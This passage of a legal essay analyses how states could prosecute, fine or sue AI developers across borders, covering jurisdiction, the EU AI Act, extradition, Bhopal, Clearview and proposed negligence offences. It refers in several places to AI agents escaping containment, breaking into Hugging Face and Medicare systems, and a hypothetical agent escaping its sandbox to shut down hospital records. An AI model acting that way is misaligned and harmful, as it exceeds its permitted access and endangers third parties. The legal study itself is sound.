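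Under article 113-2 of France's *Code pénal* (2025), a crime counts as committed in France if any of its elements happened there. Since 2016, under article 113-2-1, a crime committed through an electronic network also counts as committed in France if the victim lives there or is a company based there. French prosecutors, who are already investigating the social network X and its chatbot Grok, might use this article if a resident of Lyon died on holiday in Morocco after following a chatbot's advice. They would still have to persuade a court that the chatbot's developer committed the crime through the network, even though most of the carelessness may have happened while it was building the model.

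France and Germany also differ on when they can prosecute over a citizen's death abroad. Suppose a French tourist and a German tourist die in California after a chatbot gives them bad medical advice. France can prosecute any offence against the French tourist that carries a prison sentence, including involuntary homicide, if the family complains or American authorities report it. Germany can prosecute the German tourist's death only if the conduct was also a crime where it happened. Ordinary carelessness generally isn't a crime in California, so France could charge the company over a mistake that Germany couldn't punish.

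FIDH's *The jurisdiction of Canadian criminal courts for acts committed abroad* notes that Canada's Criminal Code rules out convictions for offences committed outside the country unless a statute provides otherwise. But courts define "outside" narrowly. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Libman* (1985), a man had run a telephone sales room in Toronto that persuaded Americans to buy nearly worthless shares in Central American mining companies. The buyers sent their money to Central America, so he argued that the fraud happened outside Canada. The Court held that Canada could try him because the offence had a "real and substantial link" with the country. It rejected older tests that placed a crime only where it was completed or where its essential part happened.

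Courts applying *Libman* must also consider international comity, the respect that states owe one another. The Court saw no conflict with comity, because other countries gain nothing when Canada lets criminals within its borders prey on citizens of those countries.

The Tumbler Ridge shooting reverses the facts of *Libman*, because OpenAI made its decisions in California and the victims died in Canada. According to Criminal Law Notebook's *Jurisdiction of the Courts*, Canada can normally claim jurisdiction when a foreigner's act abroad causes harm in Canada. A Canadian court could therefore probably try OpenAI for criminal negligence, although prosecutors would still have to prove the crime. England's corporate manslaughter law similarly applies to companies from any country if the victim suffered the fatal harm in the United Kingdom.

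### The American presumption

American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicated otherwise. The Supreme Court developed the modern version of this rule in three civil cases.

In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australians who had bought the bank's shares in Australia sued it in New York. They said the bank's Florida subsidiary had inflated its own value. Although some of the alleged deception took place in Florida, the US Supreme Court rejected the claim because the main law on securities fraud covered only shares listed on American exchanges or traded in the United States.

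*RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) set out two steps for deciding whether a US statute applies to a case with foreign elements. A judge first asks whether the statute clearly applies abroad and, if it doesn't, whether the conduct it focuses on happened in the United States. The European Community and 26 of its member states had accused a tobacco company of helping criminals launder money. The Supreme Court held that the federal racketeering law covers some crimes abroad, but that private claimants can win damages only for injuries suffered in the United States. American prosecutors can therefore sometimes bring a case under a statute when people injured abroad can't.

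In *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023), foreign distributors put an American company's trademarks on remote controls that they sold mostly in Europe. A jury awarded the company about $96 million. The US Supreme Court set the judgment aside because US trademark law covers only the use of the marks in American commerce. By five votes to four, it rejected the view that confusing American customers is enough for the law to apply.

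Effects in the United States matter less under *Abitron* than effects on a Turkish ship did in the *Lotus* judgment. Suppose Congress made it a crime to negligently release an unsafe AI model and didn't mention other countries. A Chinese developer publishes a model on a Chinese website, and an American downloads it and dies as a result. Prosecutors would probably have to show that the developer had also released the model in the United States. Selling subscriptions to Americans might be enough, but leaving the model on a website that anyone can visit might not.

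Federal statutes are presumed to apply only within the United States, but Congress can override that presumption by writing a clear statute. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act expressly covers computers abroad if their use affects American commerce or communications. American prosecutors could therefore charge an American company over a break-in to a French company's computers, if they could prove intent. The presumption doesn't govern state homicide laws, and many states can prosecute someone outside the state whose conduct causes a death inside it.

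### AI rules extend further than criminal law

A regulator can act before anyone is hurt. Under article 2, the EU's AI Act covers any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers foreign providers and deployers of AI systems if people use the systems' output in the EU. If a hospital in Vienna sends scans to an Indian firm that analyses them with AI, the Act can apply to the firm even if it never sold its system in Europe. The Act's preamble suggests a limit by referring to output *intended* for use in the EU, so the Act would probably not cover a Brazilian clinic just because a patient took its chatbot's advice while on holiday in Lisbon.

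The Act generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a company releases a model. OpenAI could rely on this exception for the attack on Hugging Face, since at least one of the models involved was unreleased. HSF Kramer notes that such an incident could still trigger the Act's duty to report serious incidents, which applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. That would also depend on how much harm the agents caused.

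Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum would be €900 million, 4,000 times the fine a French court imposed on Airbus for 228 deaths. But the Commission would punish a failure to test or report properly, and wouldn't have to prove that anyone had died.

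Under article 101, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model only if the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. National authorities fine companies for most other breaches, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover for banned uses of AI. When setting the amount, they must consider under article 99 whether the company acted intentionally or negligently.

A company can be negligent in this sense even if no manager knew about the breach. In a 2023 case about Deutsche Wohnen, a German property company, the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities could fine a company for a data protection breach without identifying a guilty employee. It was enough that the company could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules. If the Commission applies the same test to AI, it will be easier to fine a developer whose teams failed to share their test results than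 to convict it of homicide.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has had a similar reach since 2018. Article 3 applies it to companies with an establishment in the EU, and to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour there. A website isn't covered merely because Europeans can open it. The GDPR might not apply directly to the Indian firm analysing scans, because the firm sells to a hospital and not to patients, but the AI Act still could. Fines under the GDPR can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

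South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. A large foreign AI company without an office in the country must appoint a domestic representative to deal with the government. One test of size is whether it averages at least a million Korean users a day. If the representative breaks the rules in carrying out this role, the law treats the breach as the company's own. But the fine for not appointing a representative is at most 30 million won, about US$20,000, and the government has said it won't impose fines for at least the first year. The EU also requires many foreign developers to appoint a representative.

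### One death and four countries

Suppose a Californian company trains a medical chatbot and runs it on servers in Quebec, and a company in Paris offers it to patients around Europe. Both companies are careless, and a German man in Munich follows the chatbot's advice about methotrexate and dies.

| Country | Link to the death | Possible criminal case | Does an earlier foreign verdict bar it? |
|---|---|---|---|
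| Germany | The patient died there | Negligent homicide, against employees of either company | Yes, if it came from another EU country; otherwise no |
| France | The deployer worked there | Involuntary homicide, mainly against the deployer | Yes, if it came from another EU country; otherwise no |
| United States | The developer worked there | Doubtful | No |
| Canada | The servers were there | Unlikely | Usually yes |

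Germany has the strongest claim and doesn't require gross negligence. It could also fine the companies under its administrative law if their managers were at fault.

France could prosecute the deployer because its carelessness happened in Paris. The Californian developer would be harder to prosecute, because it acted in California and the victim was German. According to UNJF, French courts can also try an offence committed abroad if it is inseparable from one committed in France. To reach the developer, prosecutors would have to argue that the two companies' mistakes can't be understood separately.

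American prosecutors would struggle even though the developer is based in California. Federal manslaughter law doesn't cover a death in Munich. California has a statute on crimes that begin there and end elsewhere, but it applies only to people who acted with intent to commit a crime. Canada requires a real and substantial link to the country, and servers there probably wouldn't be enough on their own.

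The European Commission could separately fine the developer if the developer had sold a general-purpose model in the EU and negligently failed to meet its duties. Data protection authorities could also act, but only if one of the companies had mishandled personal data.

No general rule decides which country goes first. *Double jeopardy* is the rule against trying someone twice for the same crime, and most countries apply it fully only to their own verdicts. Within the EU, article 54 of the Schengen Convention extends it across borders. If a German court acquits the Parisian company's manager, France can't try him for the same acts. A German conviction also prevents a French trial if he has served his sentence, is serving it or can no longer be made to serve it.

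The same principle can protect companies from a second fine. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a €5 million Italian fine against Volkswagen, which had already paid the €1 billion fine in Braunschweig over its diesel engines. The court held that Italy couldn't enforce its fine if both fines concerned the same facts, unless Italy and Germany had coordinated their proceedings. A Commission fine for failing to report an incident would concern different facts from a homicide trial, so neither would normally prevent the other.

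Verdicts from outside Europe give less protection against a second trial. If California tried one of the developer's engineers first, Germany could try her again, although its courts would have to count any time she had already served toward a new sentence. France usually respects a foreign verdict when France's only link to the case is the nationality of the accused or the victim, but not when the crime happened partly in France. American courts regard each country as a separate sovereign with its own right to punish, so a German acquittal wouldn't protect her in California. In Canada, a previous acquittal or conviction abroad is normally a defence, as the Court noted in *Libman*. A verdict on one defendant doesn't protect another, so the developer could still face trial after a court acquitted the clinic's staff.

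### Is it fair to apply every country's law?

Developers can complain that a company serving a hundred countries must obey a hundred criminal codes, including those that punish ordinary mistakes. It may follow the strictest rules everywhere, so that one country in effect decides what people in the others can use. Only large companies can hire lawyers in every market. Some governments may also use broad AI laws to punish speech they dislike.

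The usual reply is that developers chose those markets. A company that sells subscriptions in Germany knows it has German users and can block them if it finds German law too strict. It would also be unfair to German developers if foreign competitors could sell the same product to the same people under weaker rules. This reply is convincing for a paid service. Makers of cars and medicines already comply with different rules in different countries, and developers can follow most AI safety rules at the same time, since a model can pass both a French test and a Korean one.

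The reply is weaker when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, because the developer can't recall the model and may never learn that someone in Munich is using it. OpenAI also didn't choose Australia as a market for the agent that broke into Medicare's website. But the people harmed by an escaped agent made no choice either, so it would be strange to give them less protection than paying customers. Demons hadn't chosen Turkish law, yet Turkey still had an interest in the deaths on its ship.

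For criminal cases, the Model Penal Code's rule is a reasonable compromise. Under it, a country could punish a foreign developer for gross negligence that both legal systems condemn, but not for a minor slip that was lawful where it happened. Victims of such a slip could still sue for damages, and regulators could still fine the company if it broke the rules of a market it had entered.

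## What can a state do when the company, the evidence or the money is abroad?

A state can often apply its criminal law to a foreign AI company, but it may need help enforcing that law from the country where the suspects, documents or money are. That country can refuse, as the United States did when France asked for help investigating the social network X and its chatbot Grok.

### The French investigation of X and Grok

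Paris prosecutors opened the investigation in January 2025 after two complaints about X's algorithm. Hendrix (2026), in *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*, reports that one came from a member of parliament, who objected to Musk's personal interventions in the platform's management. The prosecutors later extended the investigation to Grok, which Musk's company xAI makes. Grok had written in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection, and Holocaust denial is a crime in France. It had also turned photographs of real people into sexual images at users' request. The Next Web's *Musk fails to appear before Paris prosecutors investigating Grok's generation of child* (2026) cites a campaign group's estimate that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

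On 3 February 2026, French police searched X's Paris offices. The Paris prosecutor's office (2026) listed seven suspected offences, including complicity in spreading child sexual abuse images, and invited Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on 20 April.

Three days before the interviews, the US Justice Department refused to help. In a letter seen by the *Wall Street Journal*, it accused France of using criminal law "to regulate a public square for the free expression of ideas and opinions", contrary to the First Amendment, and of trying to draw the United States into a "politically charged criminal proceeding" (Sultan, *US Justice Department refuses to assist French probe into Musk's X*). The Paris prosecutors replied that they did not know about the letter and that the French constitution guarantees judicial independence (Sultan and Hummel, *Paris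 prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe*).

Musk and Yaccarino didn't attend, and Bernama's *France Opens Judicial Probe Into Musk and X After Interview No-Show* (2026) notes that they had no obligation to. On 6 May the prosecutors passed the case to investigating judges and added three suspected offences concerning personal data and private messages. In its statement of 7 May, the Paris prosecutor's office asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, a step that requires serious or consistent evidence but comes well before any trial. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that if they ignore a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation.

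The judges don't appear to have done this by late August, when the head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section was still calling for it in a forthcoming book, according to *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026). The case still appears to be with the judges in December 2026.

Most of the suspected offences require intent. Complicity, for example, means knowingly helping someone commit a crime, so carelessness about Grok's safeguards wouldn't be enough. The two governments are therefore arguing about free speech and sovereignty more than about negligence. Holocaust denial is generally legal in the United States, but child sexual abuse images are a crime in both countries.

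American authorities do help France with sexual deepfakes in other cases. The Paris prosecutor's office said that on 12 June 2026 they seized a deepfake website while French prosecutors were asking a judge to detain its operator, an IT worker from Nice. That case didn't involve a large American company or a French complaint about political debate.

French politicians may have made American help with the X case less likely. In October the foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, accused Musk of orchestrating online harassment of European leaders, according to AFP's *France accuses Musk of online harassment, warns of election meddling* (2026). Barrot doesn't control the judges, but X can cite such remarks when it calls the investigation political.

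### Asking another state for evidence

*Mutual legal assistance* is the formal help one state gives another in gathering evidence for a criminal case. A French judge who wants xAI's internal messages sends a request through the French Justice Ministry to the US Justice Department. If the department agrees, an American prosecutor asks an American judge for the necessary order. A presidential review group estimated in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to deal with a request.

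Under the treaty between the two countries, either can refuse a request if the case concerns a political offence or if helping would harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. Each government largely decides for itself what its essential interests are. In 2008 the International Court of Justice found that France had broken a similar treaty with Djibouti by failing to give reasons for a refusal, but it didn't order France to hand over the evidence.

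A US federal judge can issue a search warrant for a foreign case only if the conduct would be punishable by more than a year in prison had it happened in the United States. This could stop a German prosecutor from having a developer's US offices searched over a clerical error, even if it had killed someone in Munich.

Britain and Australia have agreements with the United States that let their investigators demand some data directly from American companies in serious cases. These agreements cover data that companies hold for their users, which might include chat logs. They wouldn't cover a developer's own safety tests, which are often more useful for proving negligence.

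Civil claimants can use section 1782, a US federal law that lets someone involved in a foreign case ask an American judge to order a person or company in the judge's district to provide evidence. They don't need the Justice Department's agreement. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a company could use this law to seek evidence for its complaint to the European Commission. A widow suing in Germany could use it to request test reports from a developer in San Francisco, although the judge could refuse or narrow a burdensome request.

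### Extradition and dual criminality

*Extradition* is the formal surrender of a suspect or convicted person to another state. It applies only to people, so no state can extradite a company such as xAI.

Most extradition treaties require *dual criminality*, which means that the conduct must be a crime in both countries, though not necessarily under the same name. American treaties also normally require that both countries punish it with more than a year in prison. In 2007 an American judge refused to send George Exoo, a minister from West Virginia, to Ireland on a charge of assisting a suicide. The judge found no equivalent serious crime in federal law, in West Virginia or in most other states.

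Whether a foreign negligence charge has an American equivalent depends on what happened:

| Foreign charge | Closest Californian crime | Is there probably dual criminality? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent homicide in Germany, because managers ignored repeated reports of lethal drug doses | Involuntary manslaughter, which requires criminal negligence | Yes |
| Negligent homicide in Germany, because of a clerical slip | None | No |
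| Careless omission of AI safety measures in Italy, which endangered people but hurt nobody | None of general application | No |

Dual criminality therefore lets the United States shield people within its borders from the stricter German standard. Some American states have a possible counterpart to the Italian charge, *reckless endangerment*, but that crime requires awareness of the risk and often carries no more than a year in prison. A new foreign crime of carelessly releasing a dangerous model would have the same problem unless American legislators created a matching one.

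Extradition can be refused even when the act is a crime in both countries. In the United States, a judge must find probable cause to believe that the suspect committed the crime, and the secretary of state can still refuse. The United States does extradite its own citizens, whereas France and Germany generally refuse to extradite theirs outside the EU. France would probably not extradite a French engineer whose carelessness killed an American, although it could try him itself.

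Extradition is easier within the EU. Under a European arrest warrant, judges can't check dual criminality for 32 types of serious crime if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least three years in the country that issued the warrant. The list includes computer crime and child sexual abuse images but not negligent homicide. If Germany wanted an executive living in Dublin for negligent homicide, an Irish judge could therefore ask whether the conduct would be a crime in Ireland, where careless killing is a crime only if it is grossly negligent. The methotrexate slip might not meet that standard, so it might not lead to extradition.

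### Bhopal

The Bhopal disaster is the best-known example of these obstacles combining. On the night of 2 December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India. It killed more than 5,000 people by the Indian government's count, and many more according to survivors' groups. Union Carbide, an American company, owned just over half of the Indian company that ran the factory.

Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, flew to Bhopal four days later. Police arrested him but released him on bail the same day. He returned to the United States and never went back to India for trial.

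The Indian government sued Union Carbide in New York on behalf of the victims, arguing that India's own courts couldn't handle such a large case. In 1986 the judge sent the civil claims to India under forum non conveniens, on condition that the company accept the Indian courts' jurisdiction over those claims. Union Carbide settled in 1989 for $470 million, but it never accepted the jurisdiction of India's criminal courts and didn't appear when they summoned it.

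India formally requested Anderson's extradition in 2003, nearly two decades after the disaster, on a charge of culpable homicide, a more serious crime than causing death by negligence. The United States rejected the request in 2004, reportedly citing the treaty's requirements on dual criminality and evidence. Prosecutors had to connect decisions Anderson made in Connecticut with a leak at a factory that another company operated. India tried again in 2011, but Anderson died in Florida in 2014.

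In June 2010 a court in Bhopal convicted the Indian company and seven of its former managers of causing death by negligence. The court sentenced each manager to two years in prison, the maximum, and a fine of 100,000 rupees, then about $2,100. It fined the company 500,000 rupees, about $11,000. The judge released the managers on bail the same day so that they could appeal.

India's criminal negligence law made it possible to convict the local managers, but it didn't help prosecutors reach anyone in the United States. Similarly, if a foreign AI model contributed to a disaster, prosecutors might find it easiest to charge the people who ran it locally, even if executives abroad had made the worst decisions. Bhopal also suggests that the first few days matter a great deal, because Indian police had Anderson in custody and let him leave.

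### Damages cross borders more easily than fines

A German court's judgment has no automatic effect in California, but a victim can ask a Californian court to recognise it. If the court does, she can collect from the company's assets there as though she had won in California.

Most American states have adopted a uniform law on foreign judgments for money. Under California's version, a judge must refuse to recognize a judgment if the foreign country's court system is unfair or the court that issued it had no power over the defendant. The judge can also refuse if the winner obtained the judgment by fraud or it conflicts with public policy. In 2014 a federal judge in New York barred lawyers from enforcing a $9.5 billion Ecuadorian judgment against the oil company Chevron in the United States because he found that they had won it through bribery and fraud.

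A German award for a death caused by a defective chatbot should usually pass these tests. A difference between the two countries' laws isn't enough to make a judgment contrary to public policy, so an American court could enforce the award even if the German court hadn't required proof of negligence. Defamation is an exception. Under a 2010 federal law, American courts can't enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as much as American law does, or the defendant would have lost under American law too. A doctor whom a chatbot falsely called a criminal might therefore win a judgment in Austria that she couldn't enforce in California.

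The uniform law excludes fines and penalties. As Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825, "The courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". The rule applies to fines from regulators as well as criminal courts.

| What the foreign court or regulator ordered | Will an American court enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Damages for a victim | Usually |
| A daily penalty that the company must pay the claimant | Perhaps, if it works like compensation |
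| Confiscation of the proceeds of a crime | Only with the US attorney general's approval, among other conditions |
| A criminal or regulatory fine | Generally not |

It can be hard to tell a penalty from compensation. A French court ordered a Californian art publisher to pay €2 million for breaking an order not to copy photographs of Picasso's work. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the award wasn't a penalty under California law, because the money went to the copyright owner and worked much like damages.

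That decision could affect a Dutch case about Grok. In March 2026 an Amsterdam court ordered xAI to stop generating nude images of people in the Netherlands without their consent, or pay €100,000 a day, The Next Web reports. Dutch law gives such payments to the claimant, so a Californian court might enforce them if xAI disobeyed. The claimant would still have to show that the payments were meant to compensate someone, which is harder when a campaign group sues on behalf of the public.

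### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a face-recognition service for police. European regulators found that it had broken data protection law. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company hadn't complied. The Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. These fines total about €96 million, and Clearview isn't known to have paid any of it. Britain also fined the company £7.5 million, but Clearview challenged that fine, and the case was still in court in late 2025.

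Clearview has no offices or customers in the EU, so regulators there have nothing to seize and the company can ignore their fines. In response, the Dutch regulator considered whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. In 2025 the campaign group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, which could make it risky for the managers to travel in Europe.

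Americans got more from Clearview through a class action. In 2025 a federal judge in Illinois approved a settlement that gave people whose faces were in the database a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at the time. A civil claim in the company's own country, like this one, is often the most reliable way to make an AI company pay.

Clearview is an extreme example. A company that sells subscriptions in Germany usually has a local subsidiary, a bank account or customers who owe it money, and a court can order those customers to pay the state instead. A company that wants to stay in the market also has a strong reason to pay.

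### Searches, arrests and trials in absence

The French police didn't need American permission to search X's Paris offices. But a sales office may hold few records of how engineers in California designed a model, and its employees may know little about the design.

A state can also seize local assets. In 1992 an Indian judge froze Union Carbide's shares in the company that ran the Bhopal factory because Union Carbide hadn't appeared in court. Union Carbide sold the shares in 1994 with the Supreme Court's approval, and the proceeds went towards a hospital for the victims, which helped them more than the criminal fines did.

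Suspects can be easier to reach when they travel. French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, as he got off a plane near Paris in August 2024. Noude reports that Telegram had been ignoring requests from French investigators. A month after the arrest, the company announced that it would give the authorities phone numbers and IP addresses of suspected criminals in response to valid requests. The timing suggests the arrest had some effect.

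Uren (2026), in *Musk Snubs French Authorities*, sees the summons to Musk as part of the same French strategy of putting direct pressure on executives. If the French judges issued a European arrest warrant for Musk, he couldn't safely visit any EU country. That would be a serious inconvenience for him because Tesla has a factory near Berlin, but a warrant would matter less to an engineer who never leaves California.

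Some countries can try a defendant who doesn't attend. In 2010 an Italian court convicted three Google executives in their absence of violating privacy law over a user-uploaded video of teenagers bullying a disabled boy. They received suspended six-month sentences, but an appeals court acquitted them in 2012. France also allows trials in absence, although someone who didn't know about the trial can usually demand a new one. Germany normally requires the defendant to attend trial for any serious charge.

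Convicting a defendant in their absence can publicly establish what happened and make it difficult for them to travel. But the court hears the evidence without the person who may know most about it, and other countries may refuse to extradite someone who had no real chance to present a defence. Trials in absence work better against companies, which can send lawyers.

All these measures give companies a reason to keep staff and money out of countries with strict laws. They can also make local employees suffer for decisions others made. French prosecutors called X's employees only as witnesses, but a less scrupulous government could threaten to jail such employees until the company obeyed.

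### Blocking a service

A government can sometimes stop a foreign AI service without finding anyone guilty. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok in January 2026 over its sexual images, the first countries to do so, according to The Next Web. Both restored access within about a month, after X promised better safeguards. They didn't need help from the United States, and they got a faster response than the French prosecutors did.

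Companies can also block users by country. In March 2023 Italy's data protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI cut off ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after changing how it informed users and checked their ages.

The developer's own government can demand the reverse. On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration directed Anthropic to block users abroad from two of its online models for national security reasons, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as its IPO*. The US government evidently thought that Anthropic could separate American users from foreign ones. A company that can do this will struggle to convince a foreign court that it has no control over where people use its models.

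People can get around a block with a *virtual private network* (VPN), which makes their connection appear to come from another country. A block also cuts off lawful users and doesn't compensate people already hurt. For a medical chatbot that prevents many more deaths than it causes, a court order to fix one dangerous answer would be better than a block.

### Models that anyone can download

Blocking works because users of Grok or ChatGPT send their questions to the company's servers. But if a developer publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with a powerful enough computer can download them, run the model offline and remove its safeguards.

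In January 2025 Italy's regulator acted against the chatbot of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had already published the weights of its main models, so Italians could still download the models or use them through other companies.

Publishing the weights weakens most of the other measures too. The developer can't recall the copies or fix them when they give a dangerous answer, so a court order to do either would achieve little. The developer usually has no logs of what people asked, so prosecutors have less evidence that the model contributed to a death. If the developer gives the model away, it may have no revenue, staff or customers in the country where someone died.

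A court can order a hosting site to remove a model's weights, but this works only if few people have copied them. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with selected researchers, and within about a week someone had leaked them online. Meta asked websites to take the copies down, but many stayed in circulation.

Some measures still work. French courts could easily reach a French developer that published dangerous weights, and they may be able to reach a foreign developer that has other business in France. Legislators can also make it a crime to possess certain models, as Britain has done with AI tools made to generate child sexual abuse images. A possession ban suits models with no legitimate purpose, but not a general-purpose model that sometimes gives the wrong dose of methotrexate.

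When a downloaded model causes harm, victims and prosecutors will usually have to pursue whoever ran it in their own country. If a clinic in Munich downloads free weights and builds a chatbot for its patients, it has an address, managers and probably insurance in Germany. But it may know much less about the model's faults than the developer did.

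## Should carelessness with AI become a crime everywhere?

Many countries already punish people who kill through gross carelessness, whether or not AI is involved. A new offence would matter mainly when an AI agent damages computers without anyone intending it, or when so many employees share in a company's mistakes that none of them is guilty. The case for an offence that covers these gaps is good if it applies only to companies and to serious harm, but much weaker if it punishes every careless mistake.

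### A crime of failing to prevent harm

After the attack on Hugging Face, Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia, proposed a new corporate offence. The prosecutor would have to prove two things:

1. An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set in the statute. The system doesn't have to have known or intended anything.
2. The defendant developed and deployed the system. Deployment includes using it inside the company as well as releasing it to the public.

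The company would have a defence if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm. The new offence is based on the British offence of failing to prevent fraud, which requires a prosecutor to prove that somebody committed fraud. Under the new offence, proof of the harm would be enough, so prosecutors would not have to fit an AI agent's behaviour into a hacking law that requires intent.

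Slabe describes this as "a negligence offense with the onus of persuasion reversed". He cites American precedents, including the federal crime of failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, which was central to TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024. But that crime requires a wilful failure, so Congress would be going further if it punished carelessness.

The words "developed and deployed" would also need redrafting. A clinic that runs another company's model hasn't developed it, so it might escape liability however careless it was. A developer that publishes its model's weights might be liable for what strangers do with their copies.

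Slabe doesn't say how high the threshold should be. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes one possible comparison, a draft bill from Anthropic that would let the government block models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. As a criminal threshold, this would exclude both the Hugging Face attack and the Tumbler Ridge shooting. A criminal threshold should be lower, because prosecution responds to harm that has already happened, while a block stops a product that might never hurt anyone.

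### Treating the AI's acts as the company's

In *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposes changing the rules of attribution instead, so that courts treat an algorithm's conduct as a company's own if the company controls the algorithm and claims substantial benefits from it. Signs of control include designing, monitoring and modifying the algorithm, and being able to override it or shut it down.

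Uber seems to have had all these powers over the car that killed Elaine Herzberg, so a court could say that Uber itself hit her. The case of Wanda Holbrook, whom a robot crushed at a Michigan car-parts factory in 2015, is less clear. Her employer benefited from the robot but apparently hadn't designed it and may not have been able to modify or stop it. If so, a court might attribute the robot's act to another company that could.

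This wouldn't be enough to convict Uber, because Diamantis applies the test only to acts. A prosecutor would still have to prove any state of mind the crime requires. His paper *The Extended Corporate Mind* addresses that problem by treating the algorithms a company thinks with as part of its mind. Under this approach, courts would infer a guilty state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct, whether people or software had caused it.

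*Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) goes further and argues that a company should be liable for some algorithms as though they were human employees. Applying this to Hugging Face could completely change the result. OpenAI designed its agents, could shut them down and wanted the test results. If a court also treated an agent's reasoning like an employee's, the log in which one agent called its actions "arguably unauthorized" might help prove OpenAI's intent.

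That would be a strange result for a company that was trying to keep its agents contained. American courts don't accept good precautions as a defence to an employee's crime, so they might not accept them here either. Slabe makes this objection and adds that a pattern of harmful conduct may be hard to prove. Diamantis accepts that proving control would be expensive and that several companies may control the same algorithm. In *Vicarious Liability for AI* (Diamantis, 2023), he concludes that most available ways of making companies answer for their algorithms fail his criteria.

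### What lawmakers have proposed

Italy has made it a crime to omit some AI safety measures, and Florida's attorney general has proposed criminal penalties for companies. In the US Congress, the main proposals rely on civil liability and regulation.

After California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, state legislators dropped its provisions on developers' liability and turned to transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Liability returned to American AI bills in 2026. In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws. In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

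The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this liability regime "ambitious". It fits the Hugging Face case well, since the company was a third party and OpenAI hadn't intended what the agents did. The regime would add much more to the negligence claims that victims can already bring if even careful developers had to pay.

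The draft's sponsors also want civil penalties for breaking its safety rules, and would let states pass stronger laws, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Those civil penalties alone would not give a company a criminal record.

### Socially acceptable risk

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has considered criminal law more directly, asking its committee on crime to draft a legal instrument on AI and criminal liability by the end of 2025. As independent experts, Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez (2024) advised the committee in *Discussion Paper on Criminal Liability Related to AI systems*.

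Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez describe a "negligence dilemma". Someone who releases an AI system can foresee that it might hurt people but can't predict how. If the law excuses everyone because the system acted unpredictably, nobody is responsible, but if it expects people to foresee every possible harm, liability is strict in practice. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez reject unpredictability as an excuse because it is itself a reason to take care. For example, a zoo manager who lets a tiger out can't defend himself by saying that tigers are uncontrollable. But they also think strict criminal liability would be disproportionate, given how useful AI is.

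They suggest that countries consider punishing only people who fall short of state-of-the-art standards or fail to take reasonable measures. Countries could also exempt "socially acceptable risk" under narrowly defined conditions, much as the principle of permissible risk protects makers of lane-keeping systems. Their example of such a risk is a useful chatbot that gives incorrect and possibly defamatory information once in 10,000 uses.

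That rate might be tolerable for minor errors but not for fatal ones. A medical chatbot with ten million conversations a year would give 1,000 fatal answers. Legislators would therefore have to consider how serious the harm is and how many people use the system. They would also have to decide who defines the state of the art, since an industry with poor standards could otherwise excuse itself.

### An agent shuts down a hospital's records

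Suppose Britain adopts Slabe's offence with a threshold of one death or £1 million in losses. A company in San Francisco is testing an agent that repairs slow databases. The agent escapes from its sandbox, logs in to a hospital in Leeds with a leaked password and shuts down the patient records for nine hours. A doctor who can't see that a patient is allergic to penicillin prescribes it, and the patient dies.

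Nobody intended the break-in, so the Computer Misuse Act probably doesn't apply. Corporate manslaughter would require a gross breach of a duty of care to the patient. Under the new offence, the two sides would have to prove the following:

| Issue | Who must prove it | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent shut down the records | Prosecutor | The hospital's server logs and the agent's own logs |
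| The shutdown caused the death | Prosecutor | Medical records, the doctor's testimony and an expert on allergic reactions |
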